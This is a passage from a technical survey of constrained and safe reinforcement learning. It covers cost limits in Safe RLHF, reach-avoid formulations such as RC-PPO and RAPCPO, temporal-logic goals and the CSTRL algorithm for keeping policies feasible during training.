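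*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends limiting the average cost, arguing that a constraint on every reply would make training focus on the worst violation and become brittle. Its penalty is $\max(\mathbb{E}[C] - d, 0)$, where $d$ is the limit. If two replies have costs of −10 and 5 and the limit is zero, this penalty is zero because the average is below the limit, while RePO's penalty is positive because the second reply exceeds it. The concern about brittleness is reasonable, but RePO's results suggest that penalizing individual violations can work without focusing only on the worst one. Limits on average harm remain common, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes them as the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

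### Stricter limits and what they cost

The first example shows how much reward a stricter limit can give up:

| Limit | Share of risky episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 0.1 | 10% | 1.9 |
| At most 1% of episodes with any cost | 1% | 1.09 |
| Average cost of at most 0.1 in the worst tenth of episodes | 1% | 1.09 |
| No cost in any episode | 0% | 1 |

A limit on the probability of failure is easy to explain, but it ignores how bad each failure is. Suppose the learner can also use an extreme policy that earns 1,000 at a cost of 100. If up to 1 per cent of episodes may have a cost, the best policy uses the extreme option in all of that 1 per cent. The average cost is then 1, ten times the original limit. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) makes the same objection to constraints that need only hold with high probability.

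**Limits on tail risk** take severity into account. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the expected cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. At $\alpha = 1$, it is the ordinary average. A smaller $\alpha$ focuses on worse cases but leaves less data for estimating their cost. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the estimate uses only ten of 1,000 episodes.

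*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, and can give the worst costs more weight. With weights based on CVaR, 97 per cent of replies were safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF, but the average cost was higher and the replies were less helpful as scored. A version that focused on a single point of the distribution reached only 88 per cent, and its three runs differed widely. Several other weightings reached 96 per cent with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF, so better protection against bad replies does not always make a model less helpful.

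Their constraint could also let large improvements among safe replies offset a worse tail, because it adds up the improvements over the reference model and ignores any part of the distribution that gets worse. The tail guarantee requires this deterioration to be small enough. Chittepu and colleagues report that it typically approaches zero near the end of training, but the constraint does not enforce this.

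**Limits for each state or prompt** prevent easy cases from offsetting hard ones. Suppose half of a robot's trips start at depot A and never fail, while half start at depot B and fail 20 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is 10 per cent, so the policy meets a 10 per cent limit on the average but violates the same limit applied to each depot. If no policy can do better from depot B, the operator has to stop using that depot or relax its limit.

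Hounie and colleagues apply this idea to language models by giving each training example its own multiplier. In their safety task, the model must refuse each harmful prompt with at least a set probability, and must not refuse any harmless prompt too often. A few unusual examples can make these limits impossible to meet, or possible only with too much loss of performance elsewhere. The method can therefore relax the limit for an individual example by $u$, with a penalty of $\beta u^2$ averaged over the data. In tests on small language models, it reduced the largest violations while mostly preserving performance. But limits that can be relaxed this way are no longer hard, and the multipliers apply only to training examples, so they don't enforce anything on new prompts.

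**Limits on every trajectory** are the strictest. *Saute RL* (2022) describes them as much stronger than limits on the average or on CVaR. They are difficult to enforce in standard RLHF, which also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. For fixed multipliers, the best policy in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* is

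$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{S_\lambda(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $S_\lambda$ is the combined score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away. With finite scores, the exponential is never zero. Every harmful reply that the reference model can produce therefore keeps some probability.

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) leave the model unchanged and control how it writes each reply. They track how much of a safety budget remains and heavily penalise continuations that use it up. Costs cannot be negative, so a harmless sentence cannot offset a harmful one. They prove that the ideal version of the method keeps replies within the budget with probability 1, provided that some policy has a finite expected cost when the penalty for running out is infinite.

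In tests, the practical version achieved safety rates of 91.04 per cent with Alpaca-7B and 100 per cent with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF. This version uses a large finite penalty and searches only some of the possible continuations, so it can fall short of the theorem's guarantee. The search also adds computation to every reply, and its protection depends on how well the cost model detects harm.

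### When an average is the right requirement

A limit on the average is appropriate when only the total over many episodes matters. An operator with a monthly electricity budget doesn't care which deliveries use the most energy, so a trip that uses little makes up for one that uses a lot. The same can be true of emissions or spending on repairs. In these cases, stricter limits would reduce performance for no benefit.

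Even when episodes share a budget, a limit on average cost is reliable only over many episodes. In the first example, ten episodes have an expected total cost of 1, but there is a 26 per cent chance that they will exceed it. Over 10,000 episodes, the total will almost certainly be within 10 per cent of its expected value of 1,000. An operator running only a few episodes therefore needs a margin or a limit on the total itself.

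The same quantity can also need both kinds of limit. Limiting a robot's average energy use per trip can control its electricity bill, but a trip that needs more energy than the battery holds will fail however little the other trips use.

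## How can reaching the goal be made the constraint itself?

If a delivery robot must arrive on every trip, arrival can determine which policies are allowed, and energy use can then decide among them. So and colleagues call this the *minimum-cost reach-avoid problem*. From a start state $s_0$, the learner looks for a policy $\pi$ and an arrival time $T$ that solve

$$\min_{\pi,\,T}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in G, \qquad s_t \notin U \ \text{ for } t = 0,\dots,T,$$

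where $c$ is the cost of each step, $G$ is the goal set and $U$ is the unsafe set. In this version every action has only one possible outcome. The robot may take a slow route if that saves energy, because $T$ is part of the solution. It may not stay put, even though staying put costs nothing.

### Where weights and cost limits go wrong

Most earlier methods reward arrival and then either subtract the cost or limit it. So and colleagues give a small example in which both approaches miss the best policy. Half of the episodes start in state A and half in state B:

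| Start | Action | Outcome | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | Goal 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A | Right | Goal 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B | Left | Goal 3 | 30 | 20 |
| B | Right | No goal | 0 | 0 |

The best policy goes left from both states. It always reaches a goal, at an average cost of 20.

Suppose the learner maximises the reward minus $w$ times the cost. From A, going left is better if $10 - 10w > 20 - 20w$, which means $w > 1$. From B, going left is better if $20 - 30w > 0$, which means $w < 2/3$, so no single weight makes going left better from both A and B.

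A limit on average cost fails as well. With a limit of 20, the highest reward comes from always going right from A and going left from B two thirds of the time. This policy averages a reward of 16.7, compared with 15 for the best policy, but it reaches no goal in one episode out of six. (The paper gives 23.33 instead of 16.7 because it leaves out a factor of one half, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) With a limit of 25, the robot always reaches a goal, but it still goes right from A and wastes 10 units there.

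So and colleagues acknowledge that the failure depends on the rewards. If every goal earned 20, any weight between 0 and 2/3 would produce the best policy. A cost limit would then work reliably only at exactly 20, since a lower limit would force the robot to miss some goals and a higher one would let it waste energy. In longer tasks, an equal bonus for every goal also has to be large enough.

Separate limits of 10 for start state A and 30 for start state B also recover the best policy. But to set them, the designer must already know the lowest cost of reaching a goal from each state.

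The problem can be written as a CMDP, at least for tasks with a deadline, although So and colleagues conclude that it cannot. The designer can minimise cost subject to a limit of zero on the probability of missing the goal, and in the example this gives the best policy. This formulation causes trouble in training because a limit of zero leaves no strictly feasible policy, and a cost that arises only at the end of an episode gives the learner little information about how to reach the goal.

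### A value based on the best and worst points

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, developed a value that directly measures whether a trajectory succeeds. It uses two functions of the state. The first, $g(s)$, measures the distance to the goal and is zero or negative inside it. The second, $h(s)$, measures danger and is positive only in the unsafe set. The *reach-avoid value* of a policy is

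$$V^\pi(s_0) = \min_{T}\ \max\left\{ g(s_T),\ \max_{t \le T} h(s_t) \right\}.$$

For each possible stopping time, the formula takes the larger of the distance to the goal at that time and the worst danger so far. It then takes the lowest of these results. This value is zero or negative exactly when the robot reaches the goal without first entering the unsafe set.

The same value follows from a recursion that works backwards from the end of the trajectory:

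$$V^\pi(s) = \max\left\{ h(s),\ \min\left\{ g(s),\ V^\pi(s') \right\} \right\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. To find the best policy, the learner replaces $V^\pi(s')$ with the lowest value that any action can lead to.

The table follows a robot that reaches its goal in three steps. The last column shows what happens if the state at step 1 is unsafe, with $h = 1$ instead of −1.

| Step | Distance $g$ | Danger $h$ | Value | Value if step 1 is unsafe |
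|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The hazard makes the values at steps 0 and 1 positive, but a robot that starts at step 2 never encounters it. A robot that waits at the start forever has a value of 3, no matter how little energy it uses.

Hsu and colleagues point out that solving the reaching and avoiding problems separately isn't enough. From some states, a robot can reach the goal or stay safe, but not both. From others, it can't stay safe forever but can reach the goal before it fails. For example, if running out of battery counts as a failure, a robot whose battery will eventually run out is outside the viability kernel, but it may still have enough energy to reach the goal.

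#### Why the value needs discounting

Repeated updates with the recursion don't necessarily converge. Hsu and colleagues therefore add a discount factor, as if each episode had a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at every step:

$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{g(s),h(s)\} + \gamma \max\left\{h(s),\ \min\left\{g(s),\ \min_a V_\gamma(s')\right\}\right\}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the values on the safe route become −0.17, −0.52, −0.8 and −1. A start one step further back, at a distance of 4, has a value of 0.25, so the learner wrongly treats it as infeasible. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its value is −0.86, so the learner correctly treats it as feasible.

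With exact values, every state with $V_\gamma \le 0$ is provably one from which the robot can succeed. The set of these states may leave out others from which it can succeed, but under mild technical conditions it grows towards the full set as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Discounting also breaks ties between actions. Without it, waiting a step has the same value as setting off at once, which trapped the robot in Tercan and Prabhu's maze.

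The one-sided guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks. Hsu and colleagues measured false successes, where the network predicted success from a state but the learned policy failed. The rate was 6.6 per cent for one simulated car, 7.9 per cent for another that turned more slowly, 20 per cent for a lunar lander and 23.3 per cent for a pursuit game. Simulating the policy from a given state exposes these errors if the simulator is accurate.

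On a simple navigation task, an ordinary learner trained on summed costs did well with a collision penalty of 1 but not with 0.1. When the obstacles were rearranged into two thin barriers, it failed from much of the area behind them. The reach-avoid learner succeeded from almost every state where success was possible, and it required no penalty weight.

### Putting the past into the state

The reach-avoid value doesn't account for energy use, because the total energy used can't be computed from the best and worst points of a trajectory. A learner can track this total by adding it to the state, which is called *state augmentation*.

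Tercan and Prabhu illustrate this with a driver crossing the country on toll roads. An employer reimburses tolls up to a budget, so the driver has no reason to spend less than that. Each destination gives a certain amount of pleasure, and the driver wants the best trip within the budget. The augmented state is the current city together with the remaining budget $b$. The reward for moving to city $s'$ with $b'$ left is

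$$\hat R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the journey continues,} \\ p(s') & \text{if it ends and } b' \ge 0, \\ \lambda b' & \text{if it ends and } b' < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $p(s') > 0$ is the pleasure of the destination and $\lambda > 0$ sets the penalty for overspending.

Suppose the budget is 30 dollars. From a town along the way, the driver can continue to the coast, which costs 15 dollars and gives a pleasure of 8, or to a lake, which costs 5 dollars and gives a pleasure of 5. A driver who spent 10 dollars getting to the town should go to the coast, but one who spent 20 should go to the lake, because the coast would put the trip 5 dollars over budget. A policy that depends only on the town has to treat both drivers alike.

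Tercan and Prabhu prove that this single reward ranks completed journeys in the same order as the original thresholded objectives. Standard algorithms and their convergence proofs therefore apply. But Tercan and Prabhu warn that the reward can be hard to learn from. Until the learner discovers how to stay within the budget, every journey it finishes scores below zero, while driving on scores zero, so it may learn never to finish.

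The proof compares individual journeys, and the ranking can change when outcomes are random. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and one plan gives a pleasure of 8 half the time and ends 1 dollar over budget otherwise. Its average reward is 3.5, so it ranks above a plan that always stays within budget and gives a pleasure of 3.

### How RC-PPO finds the cheapest route

So and colleagues combine the augmented state with the reach-avoid value in an algorithm called RC-PPO (Reach Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization). It adds two quantities to the state. A flag $y$ is −1 at first and changes permanently to 1 if the robot enters the unsafe set. A budget $z$ falls by the cost of each step. The algorithm then defines a new distance to the goal:

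$$\hat g(s,y,z) = \max\left\{ g(s),\ Cy,\ -z \right\},$$

where $C$ is any positive constant. This is zero or negative only if the robot is at the goal, has never been in the unsafe set and has not overspent. Since the flag records past violations, the value no longer needs a separate term for danger. It is simply the lowest $\hat g$ along the trajectory, and its recursion is

$$\hat V(s,y,z) = \min\left\{ \hat g(s,y,z),\ \hat V(s',y',z') \right\}.$$

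The lowest cost of arriving safely is the smallest starting budget for which some policy achieves $\hat V \le 0$. For the delivery robot, a budget of 3 units of energy is too small for any route, but 4 is just enough for the direct route, so the lowest cost is 4.

Training and using the policy takes three steps:

1. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws a budget at random from a range that the designer chooses. The policy and value networks take the remaining budget as an input, and a modified version of PPO trains the policy to lower $\hat V$.
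2. The algorithm makes the policy deterministic by always taking its most likely action, then retrains the value network for this policy.
3. From the current state, it searches for the smallest budget with $\hat V \le 0$ by repeatedly halving the range. The policy acts with this budget. Another network can learn to predict the answer in advance, which avoids searching while the robot is moving.

In the two-state example, the third step would find budgets of 10 from A and 30 from B, limits that a designer could set only if they already knew the solution.

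#### What the proofs cover

The original problem is exactly equivalent to searching for the smallest budget when outcomes are deterministic. The training guarantee is weaker, because So and colleagues prove only that a simplified version of the first step converges to a locally optimal policy when there are finitely many states, and such a policy may not reach the goal.

RC-PPO also discounts its value, which can make a sufficient budget look too small. The RC-PPO paper proves that discounting does no harm if every successful ending has a value far enough below zero, and it sets $g = -300$ at the goal to create this gap. However, $\hat g$ also contains $-z$, so a robot that arrives with almost no budget left ends with a value close to zero whatever $g$ is. The search may therefore settle on a larger budget than necessary.

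The paper acknowledges another drawback of merging the conditions into one number. Two policies that both fail to reach the goal can have the same value even if only one of them enters the unsafe set. The learner may therefore have no incentive to stay safe in a state from which it can't reach the goal.

#### Results on six tasks

So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, steering a robot to a target, moving a one-legged robot and a cheetah-like robot past hazards, flying a fixed-wing aircraft, and flying a quadrotor through city winds. They compared it with two constrained methods (CPPO and RESPO), PPO and SAC with fixed penalty weights, and CRL, a goal-reaching method that ignores cost.

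When the goal reward came only on arrival, the other methods had very low success rates, and RC-PPO had the highest rate on every task. The researchers then retrained the other methods with extra rewards for getting closer to the goal. RC-PPO's success rates were comparable to those of the best retrained methods, and its costs were up to 57 per cent lower than those of existing methods.

The trajectories suggest that the pendulum saved effort by swinging back and forth to build up energy gradually, although this took longer. They also suggest that the quadrotor saved energy by first flying downwind and reaching its goal sooner, since hovering uses power.

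The comparison may disadvantage CPPO. The researchers set its cost limits at a tenth, a third and all of RC-PPO's average cost, and the lower two may have been too strict for any policy that reaches the goal. However, the limits applied to discounted costs, which makes them somewhat looser. RC-PPO also outperformed PPO in a grid search over PPO's reward coefficients, which is stronger evidence because the search covered many more settings.

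They also added noise to the actions on the pendulum task. The three methods below still reached the goal every time, but their additional costs changed:

| Method | No noise | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 35.3 | 41.4 | 132.9 |
| RESPO | 92.0 | 93.6 | 179.2 |
| PPO with a low cost weight | 97.7 | 98.6 | 150.2 |

RC-PPO still had the lowest cost, but its advantage over PPO fell from 64 to 12 per cent. This fits the theory, which assumes the robot can predict exactly how much of its budget a route will use.

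### When arrival is uncertain

Pan and colleagues extend the problem to stochastic environments. The policy must minimize expected cost while reaching the goal safely with probability at least $p$ from every state where this is possible. From other states, it should maximize the probability of reaching the goal safely.

Their method uses a *reach-avoid probability certificate*, a number that the true probability of success can't fall below. They obtain it from a value that averages over the possible next states:

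$$V(s) = \max\left\{ h(s),\ \min\left\{ g(s),\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[V(s')] \right\} \right\}.$$

Here $g$ is $-M$ at the goal and positive elsewhere, while $h$ is $M$ in the unsafe set and $-M$ elsewhere, for some constant $M > 0$. They prove that, whenever $V(s)$ is negative,

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi[\text{reaching the goal safely from } s] \ \ge\ -\frac{V(s)}{M}.$$

Suppose a robot's next step takes it to the goal with probability 0.95 and into the unsafe set with probability 0.05. Then $V = \gamma(-0.95M + 0.05M) = -0.9\gamma M$, so the certificate is $0.9\gamma$. If the 0.05 outcome is instead a safe state from which the robot can never reach the goal, that outcome has a value of zero and the certificate is $0.95\gamma$. The bound is stricter when failures are crashes because the $+M$ from a crash offsets the $-M$ from a success.

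#### How discounting weakens the bound

On a route that always succeeds in $T$ steps, the value at the start is $-\gamma^T M$. The certificate is therefore $\gamma^T$, although the true probability is 1:

| Steps to the goal | Certificate at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Certificate at $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

With $p = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, the certificate can't confirm even a perfectly reliable route if it takes more than 692 steps.

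Pan and colleagues correct for this by estimating $\phi$, the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful episodes, and dividing the certificate by it. On the reliable route, $\phi = \gamma^T$ and the corrected certificate is exactly 1. Without the correction, the learner underestimates its chances of success and takes more expensive routes than it needs to.

They state that the corrected figure is not a certified bound. Dividing by the exact $\phi$ would give a lower bound on the probability of success, because the certificate never exceeds the average of $\gamma^T$ over all episodes, with failures counted as zero, and that average equals $\phi$ times the probability of success. But the algorithm estimates both the value and $\phi$ with neural networks, and it holds $\phi$ fixed while it updates the policy.

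Small errors in $\phi$ matter most on long tasks. Suppose a policy reaches the goal in 45 per cent of episodes, always in 1,000 steps, and otherwise stays somewhere safe. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the certificate is about 0.165 and the true $\phi$ is 0.37. If the network estimates $\phi$ at 0.32, the corrected figure is 0.52, so the policy appears to meet a 50 per cent requirement.

#### What the algorithm does with the estimate

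The algorithm, RAPCPO, uses the corrected figure to divide the states into two groups. Where the figure is at least $p$, RAPCPO updates the policy to lower the cost and raise the chance of success. If the gradients for these two goals conflict, it removes the conflicting part of each. Where the figure is below $p$, it updates the policy only to raise the chance of success.

Pan and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy for the corrected problem, assuming that a strictly feasible policy exists. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy's true success probability is at least $p$, and the algorithm doesn't enforce the requirement at each update.

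They set $p = 0.5$ in the main experiments. Two of the four tasks below had noise in the robot's actions:

| Task | Action noise | RAPCPO success rate | RAPCPO cost | RC-PPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | None | 78% | 61.5 | 108.3 |
| FixedWing | None | 88% | 36.8 | 56.7 |
| Safety Hopper | 10% | 94% | 43.2 | 65.2 |
| Safety HalfCheetah | 10% | 80% | 42.7 | 71.5 |

With the same number of training iterations, RC-PPO succeeded in 62 per cent of episodes on PointGoal and 74 per cent on FixedWing. RAPCPO's success rates are all well above 50 per cent, partly because it keeps optimising them after meeting the requirement. However, an operator who needs 99 per cent would reject all four policies, and the researchers' test on Safety Hopper suggests that raising $p$ would mostly raise the cost.

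These rates are averages over start states, but the requirement applies to each state separately. Some of the failures behind a rate of 78 per cent may also have been unavoidable. In So and colleagues' version of PointGoal, which Pan and colleagues adapted, the robot can start inside a hazard, where every policy fails.

Both papers count an episode as a success only if the robot reaches the goal and avoids every hazard on the way. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025) instead scores reaching and avoiding separately and compares methods by Pareto dominance, on the grounds that users may disagree about the trade-off. Separate scores make sense if the operator accepts such a trade-off. If both conditions are hard, the operator needs to know how often a policy meets both, which the separate scores don't determine. A policy that reaches the goal in 90 per cent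 of episodes and avoids hazards in 90 per cent could do both in anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent.

### Goals with several stages

*Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for requirements that involve an order of events, such as "collect the parcel, then deliver it, and never cross the playground". A program can translate such a requirement into an *automaton*, a set of stages with conditions for moving between them. Here the stages are "no parcel", "carrying the parcel", "delivered" and "failed". If the robot's state includes the current stage, the requirement becomes a reach-avoid condition, which is to get to "delivered" without entering "failed". RC-PPO's flag is an automaton with two stages.

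Other rules, such as "keep returning to the charger", never finish. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) showed how to turn these into problems of reaching a goal too. A standard learner can then maximise the probability of satisfying the rule without knowing the transition probabilities. Tercan and Prabhu cite a 2021 method by Hahn and others that handles several such rules in order of priority by constructing a single-objective problem.

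These methods concern only whether the robot satisfies the rules. Two papers from 2021 and 2022 add a cost in different ways:

- *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) takes the policies with the highest possible probability of satisfying the rule and looks for the cheapest among them.
- *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) minimises total cost while keeping the probability above a chosen bound. Its rules are in signal temporal logic, which can also express numerical limits and deadlines.

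The difference matters when every route carries some risk. In the earlier example with arrival rates of 95, 99 and 99.9 per cent, the robot always takes the long detour under the first approach, however much energy it uses. Under the second, with a bound of 98 per cent, the robot can mix the direct route and the detour and use 6.25 units of energy instead of 8.

If a rule has a deadline, the state must also include the time left. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines the robot's state with the automaton and the remaining time, then maximises reward subject to a required probability of satisfying the rule in each episode.

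### Planning with a required goal

Planning researchers, who usually assume a known model, have long studied a similar task called the *stochastic shortest path problem*. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty* (2018) defines it as reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost. It assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and that every action outside the goal has a positive cost.

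Under these assumptions, minimising the undiscounted cost is enough to make the robot arrive, because never arriving would have infinite cost. The delivery robot can wait at zero cost, which breaks the second assumption.

The problem can recur in a different form when there are several costs. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) ranks the costs by priority and also requires the robot to satisfy a temporal-logic rule. Some of the costs add up along the route, while others depend only on its worst step.

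Suppose the robot's first priority is to minimize the highest risk on any single step, and it has already taken a step with a risk of 3. It can then go round in circles without raising that maximum, as long as each further step has a risk of 3 or less. Zhang and colleagues found that such loops can prevent the robot from reaching the goal, and they solved the problem by limiting the number of steps.

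Related planning work includes *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) and the survey *Multi-Objective Search* (2025).

### From one cost to a feasible front

RC-PPO and RAPCPO each minimise a single cost, so neither produces a feasible Pareto front for an operator who cares about both energy and wear. Running either method once for each cost would not be enough, because minimising energy alone gives the direct route and minimising wear alone gives the detour, without the trade-offs in between.

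The simplest extension would be to minimise a weighted sum of the costs and give the networks the weights as an extra input. In a deterministic task, this finds the corners of the front, and choosing randomly between those policies gives the rest of the front.

However, choosing routes at random may not help if limits apply to each trip. The earlier middle route uses 6 units of energy and causes 5 units of wear, and no weighting selects it. Flipping a fair coin to choose between the direct route and the detour does better on average, but half of the trips then take the detour, which uses 7 units of energy. If the battery holds only 6, the operator needs the middle route or the direct one.

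RC-PPO could find such routes if it tracked a separate budget for each cost. With $m$ costs, the distance to the goal would become

$$\hat g = \max\left\{ g(s),\ Cy,\ -z_1,\ \dots,\ -z_m \right\}.$$

The proof that links $\hat g$ to safe arrival treats each condition separately, so it extends directly to several budgets. Instead of one smallest budget, each start state then has a set of smallest combinations. In the delivery task, the algorithm could fix the energy budget and search for the smallest workable wear budget:

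| Energy budget | Smallest wear budget |
|---|---|
| 3 | None |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 |

The combinations (4, 6), (6, 5) and (7, 3) are the feasible front among single routes.

The number of searches would grow quickly with the number of costs. With ten levels for every budget except the last, two costs require ten searches from each start state and four costs require 1,000. The networks would also have to learn how to act under every combination of budgets, including many that no route can meet. An error near the boundary could make an impossible combination look achievable.

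Random environments add a further difficulty because the amount a route will use is no longer known in advance. RAPCPO avoids this by minimising expected cost, so an extension could learn a value for each cost and take the operator's weights as an input. But the probability of success and $\phi$ both depend on the policy, which changes with the weights, so the estimates of both would have to be accurate at every weighting. If they were too optimistic at one weighting, the algorithm could accept a policy that saves energy by reaching the goal too rarely, and that policy could displace feasible ones from the front.

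## Can every policy tried during training be kept feasible?

An algorithm can return a feasible policy after trying thousands of infeasible ones. Those failures do no harm if the delivery robot trains in a simulator, but each is a real missed delivery or collision if it trains on real roads or keeps learning after deployment. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) formalises the stricter requirement that every policy in the training sequence must satisfy the constraint and the last one must also maximise the return.

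Keeping every policy feasible is difficult because a learner has to try actions whose consequences it doesn't yet know. If the limit allows some failures, the learner can try untested policies rarely enough to stay within it. But if no failures are allowed, someone has to know in advance which actions can lead to failure.

### Trying new policies within the limit

Li and colleagues take the first approach with an algorithm called CSTRL (Constrained Smooth Tchebycheff Reinforcement Learning). It starts with a strictly feasible policy and its expected costs. The rewards, costs and transition probabilities are otherwise unknown.

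After each episode, CSTRL updates its estimates and treats the uncertainty in them differently depending on their purpose:

- It adds a bonus to each estimated reward, so rarely tried actions look attractive. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so four times as many tries halve it.
- It looks for a candidate policy using optimistic cost estimates. This keeps policies that might be feasible under consideration.
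- It then calculates a pessimistic cost for the candidate, using the highest plausible costs and the least favourable plausible transition probabilities.

If even the pessimistic cost is within the limit, the robot follows the candidate. Otherwise a biased coin decides, before the episode starts, whether the robot follows the candidate or the known safe policy. With a pessimistic cost $\bar C$, a limit $\tau$ and a safe policy that costs $\gamma$, the probability of using the safe policy is

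$$\psi = \frac{\bar C - \tau}{\bar C - \gamma}.$$

The average cost is then at most $\psi\gamma + (1-\psi)\bar C = \tau$. With several constraints, CSTRL uses the largest $\psi$ that any of them requires.

Suppose the robot may miss 10 per cent of deliveries and the known safe policy is the direct route, which never fails. As the robot collects data on a candidate, the coin might change like this:

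| Estimated failure rate | Optimistic estimate | Pessimistic estimate | Chance of trying the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 35% | 29% |
| 12% | 6% | 18% | 56% |
| 8% | 6% | 10% | 100% |

In the first row, even if the candidate fails 35 per cent of the time, the robot fails in only 10 per cent of episodes overall.

"Zero violation" therefore describes the policy including the coin toss. The candidate policy that the coin sometimes selects may break the limit on its own. In the first episode, before there is any data, the robot chooses its actions at random with probability 0.1. Over a million training episodes, the guarantee allows about 100,000 missed deliveries. That may be fine for parcels, but few operators would call the training safe if each failure were a collision.

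### A scalarisation that reaches the whole front

CSTRL needs a single number to optimise, and a weighted sum is a poor choice because it can't single out a point in the middle of a flat side of the feasible front. Li and colleagues use the *smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation* instead. It measures how far each objective falls short of $V_i^*$, the best value that any feasible policy achieves on that objective alone. The learner minimises

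$$\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^m \exp\left(\frac{\lambda_i\,(V_i^* + \iota - V_i^\pi)}{\mu}\right),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the operator's weights, $\iota$ is a small positive constant and $\mu > 0$ controls the smoothing. When $\mu$ is small, the result is close to the largest weighted shortfall.

With the 10 per cent limit, the robot stays put in a tenth of episodes under the best feasible policies and splits the rest between the direct route and the detour. At equal weights, a weighted sum gives every such split the same score. The smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation has a single best split, with each route used in 45 per cent of episodes, for average costs of 4.95 in energy and 4.05 in wear. If energy has twice the weight of wear and $\mu$ and $\iota$ are very small, the robot takes the direct route in 60 per cent of episodes and the detour in 30 per cent, and both costs average 4.5.

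Li and colleagues prove that the minimisers over all positive weights are exactly the policies on the feasible front, and that all minimisers for a given set of weights have the same values. The set of feasible value vectors is convex with flat sides, so a straight line (or a plane, with more objectives) touches it at any chosen point of the front. The scalarisation is constant along curves that bend, and some weights make one of these curves touch the line at that point and nowhere else. The proof requires policies that can randomise, so it does not cover the case where the operator accepts only deterministic ones.

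$V_i^*$ is also unknown, so CSTRL trains an extra policy for each objective, using the same coin toss to keep it within the limits. With two objectives, the robot makes three runs per training episode.

### How many episodes the guarantee needs

For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Li and colleagues prove that the scalarised value of the returned policy is within

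$$\tilde O\left((1 + \phi H)\,H^2|S|^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{T}} + \frac{H^2}{\mu T} + \frac{\mu}{T}\right), \qquad \phi = \max_j \frac{d^2}{(\tau_j - \gamma_j)^2},$$

of the best feasible one. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. For a limit on the total cost of an episode $d = H$, and for a limit on the expected cost at one step $d = 1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this bound holds, and a companion theorem gives the same probability that every policy the robot executes meets every limit.

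The main error shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. If the safe policy's margin, $\tau_j - \gamma_j$, halves, $\phi$ quadruples and the robot needs about 16 times as many episodes for the same bound. When the margin is narrow, the coin rarely selects the candidate, so the robot learns little from most of its trips.

The bound is very loose for practical purposes. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\phi = 100$, it falls below 1 only after about $4 \times 10^{16}$ episodes, even ignoring the hidden factors. Actual learning could be far faster, but the paper contains no experiments testing this. The theorems also cover only finite sets of states and actions, so they don't apply to a neural network that steers using camera images.

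The returned policy has an occupancy measure equal to the average over all executed policies. Each executed policy meets the cost limits, and expected costs are linear in the occupancy measure, so the returned policy meets the limits too. However, the formula for this average uses the true transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't have. An operator can instead draw one of the executed policies at random before each episode, which gives the same expected rewards and costs.

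### Exploring once for every preference

CSTRL has to explore again whenever the operator changes the weights. PF-CSTRL, the preference-free version, first explores without using the objectives, rewarding the robot for visiting states and trying actions about which it has little data. The same coin toss keeps each policy within the limits. Afterwards, the operator can name any weights, and PF-CSTRL computes a policy from the stored data in $K$ planning iterations, without further driving.

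The error bound has one part for exploration and one for planning:

$$\tilde O\left(\phi H^4|S|^2\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{T}}\right) + \tilde O\left(\frac{H}{\sqrt K} + \frac{H^2 + \mu^2}{\mu K}\right).$$

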